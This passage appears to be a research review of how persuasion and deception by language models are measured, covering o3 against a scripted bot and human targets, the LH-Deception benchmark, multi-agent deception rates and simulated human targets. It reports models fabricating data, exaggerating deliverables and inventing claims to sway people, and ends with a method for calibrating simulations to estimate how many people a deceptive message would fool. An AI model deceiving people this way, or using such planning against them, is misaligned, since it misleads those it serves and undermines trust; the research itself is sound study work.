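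### The bot that answers only when asked

Another language model, GPT-4o, read each message to the bot and recorded the facts disclosed and the questions asked. The bot then replied from a script, answering questions about its knowledge and values truthfully but never volunteering anything.

In one condition, the persuader could see what the target knew and valued. In the other, this information was hidden and the persuader had to ask for it. Each persuader played about 200 games per condition. The human results came from 124 people who had taken part in the 2025 study.

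When the information was shown, o3 won 65% of its games and people won 22%. When it was hidden, o3 won 6% and people won 29%. Both differences between o3 and people were significant (p < 0.001). People's win rates didn't differ significantly between the two conditions (p = 0.071). Some participants won none of their games and others won all of them.

The earlier study had found the same pattern with o1-preview, a model from September 2024. It won 78% of games with the information shown and somewhere between 10% and 20% with it hidden. (The paper's figures for the hidden condition don't agree with one another.)

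When the information was hidden, o3 averaged 5.3 disclosures and 4.7 questions per game, while people averaged 2.5 disclosures and 6.1 questions. The order of disclosures and questions probably mattered as well. In one published game, o3 opened with a message containing four facts and didn't ask about the bot's values until its fourth message.

But revealing too much only partly explains o1-preview's failures. In 2025, Moore and colleagues found that the model made the game unwinnable only about an eighth of the time in the hidden condition. In most of the games it failed, it could still have won by disclosing the right two facts.

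The researchers then varied the instructions, with 20 games for each version. A hint that it could ask questions did not help o1-preview. It won 60% of hidden games after reading an example of a successful game, and 80% when it had to choose its moves from a menu that included asking what the target knew and wanted. It could evidently use the answers once it had asked the questions.

Moore and colleagues interpret o3's failure as a sign that it lacks a causal understanding of other minds. The menu result suggests a narrower explanation, at least for o1-preview, which is that the model didn't take the initiative to ask. The researchers accept that their results could also reflect limits in planning or memory, a poor fit with such an unhelpful partner, or errors by GPT-4o. In a check of 74 messages from all three experiments, GPT-4o missed 8 of the 34 that disclosed a fact. A persuader might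 therefore disclose the right fact without getting credit, but this could happen to people as well as o3.

### People who play the bot's part

For the next experiment, Moore and colleagues recruited 152 people and assigned each to be a persuader or a target. The targets received assigned values and five facts, as the bot had. They could earn a dollar per game for choosing the best proposal, and persuaders could earn a dollar for each success. Players learned only afterwards whether the other player was a person or o3.

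Each target chose a proposal before the conversation began, when the assigned values and the five facts allowed only one correct choice. Of the 413 games, 47 were never finished, and in 182 of the other 366 the target's first choice was wrong. The researchers excluded both groups, leaving 184 games.

This is a poor result for the rational target model. The experimenters had set these people's goals and knowledge themselves, and the model still failed to predict half of their first choices. Some may have misread the instructions or followed their own opinions about school lunches. A rough calculation gives an idea of how few may have reasoned as the bot does. Suppose that a share *r* of first choices followed the bot's rule and the rest were guesses among the three proposals:

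*r + (1 − r) / 3 = 184 / 366*

This gives an *r* of about 25%. On that assumption, about half of the games the researchers kept also began with a lucky guess, so excluding wrong first choices would have removed many of the targets who didn't follow the rule, but far from all.

In the remaining games with the information shown, o3 persuaded 66% of targets and people persuaded 35% (p = 0.005). With the information hidden, o3 persuaded 51% and people 34%, but this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.103). That second result is too weak to support the abstract's claim that language models outperformed people in every condition with human targets.

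The change from the bot to the role-players is much clearer. In the hidden condition, people had a large lead over o3 with the bot and none with the role-players. Combining the paper's estimates from the two experiments gives a z-score of about 4.7 for this change. If there were no real change, a difference this large would occur by chance less than once in 100,000 times. This is strong evidence that people lost their advantage, but there is only weak evidence that o3 gained one.

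The researchers compared all the success rates with the 7.5% that random disclosure would achieve. That baseline is sensible for the bot, which never changes its choice without a reason, but people may change theirs without one. A target who picked a proposal at random at the end would choose the persuader's a third of the time, and human persuaders succeeded in 34% and 35% of games. It is hard to tell whether they had any effect, because there was no comparison group of targets who had a conversation without persuasion. The rates for o3 are too high for random choices to be a likely explanation.

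### People with their own views

In the last experiment, the 79 participants included targets who could follow their own opinions. These targets first completed a survey that asked, for example, whether they would prefer the speed of AI development to increase or decrease, on a five-point scale. The researchers converted the answers into likes, dislikes and indifference, and chose a game that matched them where possible. Persuaders knew which proposal they had to promote. In the shown condition, they also saw what the target knew and the target's survey answers.

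A persuader could now also win by changing what the target cared about, which is closer to advertising or politics. But the researchers had to infer the target's values instead of assigning them, so their model of the target is less certain.

Of the 422 games, 52 were never finished. In another 224, the target's first choice didn't match the survey answers, so the researchers excluded those too and kept 146. The survey-based model predicted 39% of first choices, hardly better than the 33% expected from guessing.

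The exclusions also removed 75% of o3's completed games but only 49% of the human persuaders'. Targets chose before reading any messages and didn't know who was writing to them, so the persuaders can't have caused this gap. The two groups of targets must have differed from the start. There were few participants and each played several games, so a handful of unusual people could have caused that difference.

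The table shows the results of all three experiments, with the number of human-target games in brackets.

| Target | Target's knowledge and values | o3 succeeded | People succeeded | p-value for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bot | Shown | 65% | 22% | < 0.001 |
| Bot | Hidden | 6% | 29% | < 0.001 |
| Role-players | Shown | 66% (35) | 35% (62) | 0.005 |
| Role-players | Hidden | 51% (43) | 34% (44) | 0.103 |
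| People with their own views | Shown | 94% (18) | 54% (48) | 0.013 |
| People with their own views | Hidden | 43% (23) | 37% (57) | 0.582 |

The 94% is 17 games out of 18, and the researchers had excluded three quarters of the games with that group of targets. Correcting for seven hypothesis tests raises the p-value for o3's lead in that condition from 0.013 to 0.051. When the researchers put the excluded games back in, o3's lead over people was significant in both conditions, even after the correction. The evidence that o3 was at least as persuasive as these participants is therefore fairly good, but the size of any lead is uncertain.

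The evidence that o3 benefited from seeing the survey answers is weaker. Its success rate rose from 43% to 94% (p = 0.005), but the effect was no longer significant when the excluded games were counted (p = 0.127). People's success rate rose from 37% to 54%, which wasn't significant (p = 0.077). o3's rise was significantly larger than people's (p = 0.043), but not after the correction.

### Why people lost their lead

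Moore and colleagues worked out what the bot would have chosen after each conversation with a role-player. This table's last column gives the share of those conversations that would have persuaded the bot.

| Persuader | Target's knowledge and values | Persuaded the bot | Persuaded role-players | Same conversations would have persuaded the bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Hidden | 29% | 34% | 2% |
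| People | Shown | 22% | 35% | 0% |
| o3 | Hidden | 6% | 51% | 2% |
| o3 | Shown | 65% | 66% | 17% |

One of the researchers' explanations is that human targets are more helpful than the bot. If targets volunteer what they know and want, o3 no longer has to ask and only has to work out the right facts to disclose, which it did well with the bot. It did ask much less with role-players, averaging 0.4 questions per hidden game. But almost none of its successful conversations would have persuaded the bot, whereas most would have if o3 had used what it heard to choose the right facts. The researchers conclude that helpful targets can't be the whole explanation.

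Ties account for part of the gap between the bot and people. In the example, A and C are tied after the first disclosure. The bot stays with C, while an obliging person might switch to A. In 20% of the games with role-players, the target and the bot would have made different choices that were equally good given what the target knew. But ties should help every persuader, so they don't explain why o3 gained more than people did.

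Human error is another possible explanation, though the researchers doubt that it helped o3 with the role-players, because the bot would never have made a better choice than the person did. This is weak evidence, as the example shows. C is the worst of the three proposals once all the facts are known, so a person who abandons it, even by mistake, can't do worse than a bot that keeps it.

The researchers also suggest that o3 succeeded with people by flooding them with information. With role-players, its messages averaged about 250 characters and the human persuaders' about 80 to 90. In the hidden condition, it disclosed 4.4 facts per game and people disclosed 1.9. But the paper's own analysis gives this idea little support. The number of facts disclosed had no significant relationship with success in either experiment with human targets, and longer messages went with less success among role-players.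 (Nearly all the long messages came from o3, so the analysis can't separate the effect of length from the effect of the persuader very well.)

GPT-4o converted each message sent to the bot into a list of disclosures and questions, so rhetoric and invented details had no effect on the bot. In one game, o3 told the bot that A's effect on safety was worth about ten points and its other effects about three each. This claim didn't affect the bot, but a person might have believed it. In a conversation about school lunches, a role-player preferred A because it gave pupils more choice. After o3 claimed that extra options could lead pupils to throw away up to a fifth of their food, the role-player began to move away from A.

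A few dialogues can't show how often made-up claims worked. The researchers have published their data, so somebody could mark every claim as true, false or invented and compare the success rates. If o3 won mainly when it made things up, the difference between the bot and people would come largely from a rule of the game that protected only the bot from lies.

### Predicting success from one target to another

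Moore and colleagues designed the three experiments to gradually trade internal validity for external validity. Internal validity is how confidently a result can be attributed to a particular cause, and external validity is how far the result applies outside the experiment. Only the right facts can persuade the bot, so regular success in the hidden condition is good evidence that a persuader can find out what a target knows and wants and use that information. People with their own views are more like real targets, but they might agree because of a fact, an argument, a made-up claim or a wish to be polite.

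The results show that a model can fail to persuade a scripted target and still persuade people. In this task, o3 persuaded about half of the role-players and 43% of the people with their own views, but a developer who had tested it only on the bot, with the information hidden, would have concluded that it was a very poor persuader.

These experiments used the 16 April 2025 version of o3, whose results with the bot replicated those of o1-preview. GPT-5, released four months later, was better than people at planting false beliefs in Slater and colleagues' scripted characters, so the models of 2026 may no longer fail on the bot.

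The experiments provide much less evidence on whether success with a scripted target predicts success with people. With the information shown, o3 did well against all three targets, but that is one persuader in one condition. Most of its successful conversations with role-players would have failed to persuade the bot, so it was succeeding in a different way. A better test would have the people who won every game against the bot try to persuade other people. The researchers suggest comparing the same persuaders on the bot and on people with their own views. They also expect that people might beat o3 when the target thinks carefully about each message, but they didn't vary how carefully their human targets thought.

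## Language models playing the person deceived

A language model that plays the target can answer in its own words, doubt a claim or ask a question that no programmer foresaw. Researchers can run it thousands of times, ask what it believes after every message, and try deceptions on it that would be unethical to try on people. The test is direct if the intended target is also a language model, like the attack agents that met decoy networks. For a human target, the test's validity depends on whether the model reacts as people do.

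### A manager told to watch for deception

*LH-Deception* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studies whether language models mislead a manager during a long project. One model, the performer, works through 14 consulting tasks for a start-up, such as analysing interviews with users, while another model plays the manager. Random events put the performer under pressure. Some come close to ordering deception, such as one in which the chief executive tells the consultants to exaggerate what they will deliver. Others only create a temptation. A mild event removes part of the survey data, and the most severe version removes all of it, so that the performer can either admit the gap or make up results.

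The performer gets up to three attempts at each task. After each attempt, the manager updates three scores between −1 and 1, for trust, satisfaction with the work and comfort with the relationship. It then decides whether the task is complete and writes feedback. When the project ends, an auditor, also a language model, reads the whole record and marks each attempt as deceptive or not.

Across 20 projects per model, the auditor flagged between 21% of attempts (Claude Sonnet 4) and 79% (DeepSeek V3-0324, from March 2025). Models that deceived more often ended with lower trust scores, and Xu and colleagues conclude that deception erodes trust. But a manager who had been fooled would have no reason to lose trust. The low scores suggest that many of the deceptions failed, although the instructions also allowed the manager to lower trust because of poor work.

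This manager was hard to fool because, unlike most human managers, it started the project with a list of kinds of deception to look for. Its instructions list falsification, concealment and equivocation, and also count outside data presented as the company's own as a form of deception.

Part of the link between deception and trust also comes from the design. The manager is instructed to use its feedback to raise concerns about honesty when its trust falls, and the auditor reads that feedback before judging the attempt. An unfounded accusation could lead the auditor to flag an honest attempt. Hiding the feedback from the auditor would remove this problem.

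Xu and colleagues used human evaluations to check the auditor, but the managers in their experiments were all language models, so the trust scores don't show how a human manager would react. Evaluators could still use the records to calculate a success rate against the simulated manager by counting the deceptive attempts it accepted without losing trust.

### How often a model deceives and how often it succeeds

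The share of conversations in which a target is deceived depends on two quantities:

*share deceived = share with an attempt × success rate of attempts*

Suppose one model attempts deception in 80% of conversations and succeeds in 5% of its attempts, while another attempts it in 20% and succeeds in half of its attempts. The first deceives its target in 4% of conversations and the second in 10%. A deception planner attempts deception whenever somebody runs it, so only the success rate per attempt measures its efficacy.

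Most tests of language models measure the first quantity, and the result depends heavily on how researchers count. In *What Game-Theoretic Benchmarks Miss*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues put four copies of GPT-5.4 in a simulated world where the agents gathered food and water and messaged each other. Each agent saw only its own region. Depending on the condition, all four had the goal of keeping their shared settlement alive, each had the goal of ending up with the most resources, or their goals were mixed. The prompts didn't mention deception.

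The researchers counted a message as deceptive if it didn't match what the sender had observed. They also compared each agent's private plan with what it then did. The table uses the fuller results from Shi (2026) in *The Structure of Deception*, where a turn is one agent's part in one round.

| Goals | Deceptive share of checkable messages | Deceptive messages per 100 turns | Turns with planned deception |
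|---|---|---|---|
| All cooperative | 28.65% | 23.25 | 4.75% |
| Mixed | 19.31% | 14.20 | 10.15% |
| All competitive | 21.65% | 7.95 | 24.65% |

Cooperative agents look somewhat more deceptive than competitive ones per message, and almost three times as deceptive per turn. But competitive agents look five times as deceptive as cooperative ones when the measure is planned deception. The results differ because competitive agents often planned to withhold information and then said nothing. Between 61% and 93% of the turns with planned deception, depending on the condition, contained no deceptive message.

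The definition of a deceptive message treats a true report as fabricated if the agent passing it on has never visited the region it describes. Cooperative agents sent about twice as many messages as competitive ones, and if more of those messages were second-hand, that could explain part of their higher deception rate.

None of the six measures in this experiment records whether the agents who received false messages believed them. Another experiment in Shi's thesis shows that agents can deceive often without succeeding. Five copies of GPT-5.2 repeatedly played a game about splitting a restaurant bill, in which each announced an order and then chose one. They chose something other than what they had announced 97% of the time, but earned only what purely selfish players would be expected to earn. Everybody ordered the expensive dish anyway, so the false promises didn't get anyone to order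 the cheap one.

The same thesis gives a reason to doubt what models report about how much they trust others. In groups that mixed different models, some agents reported growing trust in the agents that were exploiting them, even though they saw everyone's promises, choices and earnings after each round.

Details of the scenario and the scoring also change the measured rate of deception. In *LH-Deception*, GPT-4o deceived more as pressure rose, but less at the most extreme level, where it tended to remind itself to be honest. An auditor that read the whole record found 7.1% more deceptive cases than one that saw only the step after each event. To account for the scenario's influence, *DecepEval* (2026) runs each of its 1,532 cases in a neutral version and in a version with an inducement to deceive, so that researchers can measure how much the inducement adds to the rate. This comparison doesn't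 measure how well the deception works.

### Comparisons with real people

*Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) used old posts from r/ChangeMyView, where members mark the replies that changed their view. The study paired each of 3,016 successful replies with an unsuccessful reply to the same post. Eight language models then played the person who had written the post and judged whether each reply changed their mind. The models' judgments matched the real person's on 54% to 59% of the replies, with GPT-5.5 scoring highest. Random guessing would match on 50%.

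All eight models were harder to persuade when they predicted the poster's reaction as outside observers than when they played the poster. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, for example, accepted about 75% of the unsuccessful replies as the poster and about 17% as an observer. A researcher could therefore make the same deception look strong or weak by changing the simulated target's instructions.

The test is demanding because the models had to predict a stranger's reaction from a single post. Other people might also do badly at this, but Chen and colleagues compared the models only with the original posters. A simulator can be wrong about individuals and still get the average right, which is enough to estimate a success rate.

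Wang and Hu (2026), in *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, compared how often language models and people relied on an AI, on average. The human data came from an earlier experiment in which 50 people saw the beginning of an AI's answer and chose whether to rely on it or look up the answer themselves. The published results give the share who relied on it for 15 combinations of subject and expressed certainty. The closest model was off by an average of 22.5 percentage points. Its error on the differences between subjects was 8.3 points, whereas assuming no differences would have given an error of 4.6. Wang and Hu calculate that repeating the experiment with new people would give an error of about 3.5.

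Another model, Qwen 72B, put the 15 combinations in roughly the right order (a rank correlation of 0.87), but its percentages were off by 31 points on average. Such a model might help choose which messages to try on people, but it couldn't predict how many people would believe them. The models tested were all open and had at most 72 billion parameters, so stronger models might do better.

A simulated target can go wrong in more ways when it has to hold a conversation. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 argue with people and with simulated targets. Both reported how much they agreed with a claim after each message. The first simulated target was an ordinary language model. The second was a language model that also had a description of how the relevant beliefs were connected. The third kept its beliefs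 in a Bayesian network, a set of linked probabilities that a program updated after every message, and used a language model only to interpret arguments and write replies.

Another persuader merely repeated that the claim was true or false. This moved the ordinary language model about 8 points further on a 100-point scale than GPT-5's arguments did. In one conversation about internet censorship, repetition moved the model's reported belief from 3 to 92, while GPT-5 left it at 3. The Bayesian target moved about 7 points less under repetition than under argument. The human participants all faced GPT-5, so the comparison rests on the assumption that people would resist mere repetition. That is surely true of most people, but it would be easy to test.

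The choice of target also changed which persuader looked best. Among six persuaders, including five advanced language models, the one that only repeated itself came second against the ordinary language model, first against the language model with the added description, and last against the Bayesian target. A planner trained against either of the first two targets could learn to do without arguments.

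*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) found a similar tendency to cooperate when it compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on the same 165 tasks. The simulated users volunteered more information at the start and objected less when something went wrong. The paper still defends simulation for quick, repeatable experiments and broad comparisons between models, as long as researchers test claims about real users on people. That seems a reasonable use for deception planners too, because a simulated target can expose a plan that fails at the first question before anyone pays to recruit volunteers.

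### When deceiver, target and judge are all models

Models trained on similar text may respond to the same cues. A model playing the deceiver might choose a phrase because it sounds trustworthy, the simulated target might accept it for the same reason, and a model acting as judge might rate the target's reaction as natural. Using models from different companies may not solve this, since Chen and colleagues found that the models they tested agreed with one another considerably more than with people.

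The Bayesian target shows how misleading a model's judgement can be. GPT-5.4 rated its conversations 81 out of 100 for human-likeness, compared with 80 for real people and 65 for the ordinary language model. Moore and colleagues then tested how closely the simulated targets reproduced the beliefs of particular people who had started from similar views. The average error was 0.143 for the Bayesian target and 0.145 for the ordinary language model. The judge had found a large difference between the two, but the comparison with people found almost none. (The second test covered a single claim, and the researchers call it a pilot.)

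Other people's answers had a slightly larger error, 0.151, but the simulated targets' lower error doesn't mean they answer more like people. If people's answers are spread evenly over a range, a guess in the middle misses by a quarter of the range on average, while another person's answer misses by a third. Simulated targets that all gave middling answers would do well on this measure even though none of them was stubborn or gullible, and a deceiver needs to know how many people of each kind there are.

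A simulated target may also have information that a real target would lack or overlook. A model asked to play Danielle, whom a stranger tries to lure to his house, was probably trained on many stories that begin this way. A model's instructions can also reveal the trick. If they say that Ben hasn't ordered anything, Ann's message about a parcel immediately looks false, but a real person in Ben's place might not stop to think about his orders. This error makes deception look harder, while excessive agreeableness makes it look easier, so the two can cancel out in some scenarios but not in others.

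Giving the model a more suspicious character may not help. *Theory-Guided Deception Detection* (2026) describes an experiment in which models played characters such as an FBI agent or an undergraduate. The character made no meaningful difference to how accurately the models detected lies or how readily they judged statements true.

### Calibrating on harmless cases

Moore and colleagues suggest judging a simulated target's errors against the variation among people who start with the same beliefs. One can extend this idea to deception planners without deceiving anybody. Suppose a researcher wants to know how many people would leave home after a false message about a parcel:

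1. Decide who the intended targets are, what response counts as success, and how large an error is acceptable. Here success could mean leaving within an hour without checking the message.
2. Write true messages that vary the things the deception depends on, such as the sender, the distance to the shop and how easy the message is to check.
3. Add some true messages that sound false, to measure suspicion, and a group that gets no message, to measure how many people go out anyway.
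4. Give people and simulated targets the same information, with no hint about deception. Use half of the messages to adjust the simulation and keep the other half for testing it.
5. On the second half, compare the average responses, the differences between messages and the variation between individuals. The errors should be close to those between two groups of people, and smaller than those of a simple rule that predicts the same response to every message.
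6. Stop adjusting the simulation and try the deceptive messages on it.

The planner should write some of the true messages itself. A planner searches for whatever works best on the simulated target, so it is likely to find weaknesses that people don't share. If its true messages persuade the simulated targets much more often than they persuade people, its false ones probably will too.

Suppose the simulation overestimated the response to true test messages by 5 to 15 percentage points, and a false message then gets 70% of the simulated targets to leave. If the simulation makes similar errors with false messages, an estimated 55% to 65% of people would leave. Tests with true messages can support that assumption only while the recipient can't tell true messages from false ones. Somebody who phones the shop will learn whether there is a parcel, so success in this example requires the target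 to leave without checking.

The estimate applies to people like the participants, to similar messages and stakes, and to the version of the language model the researcher tested. A new version needs a new comparison with people. Calibration on parcel messages would be of very little use for predicting how staff at an enemy headquarters would respond, because they expect deception and have much more to lose by believing a false report.
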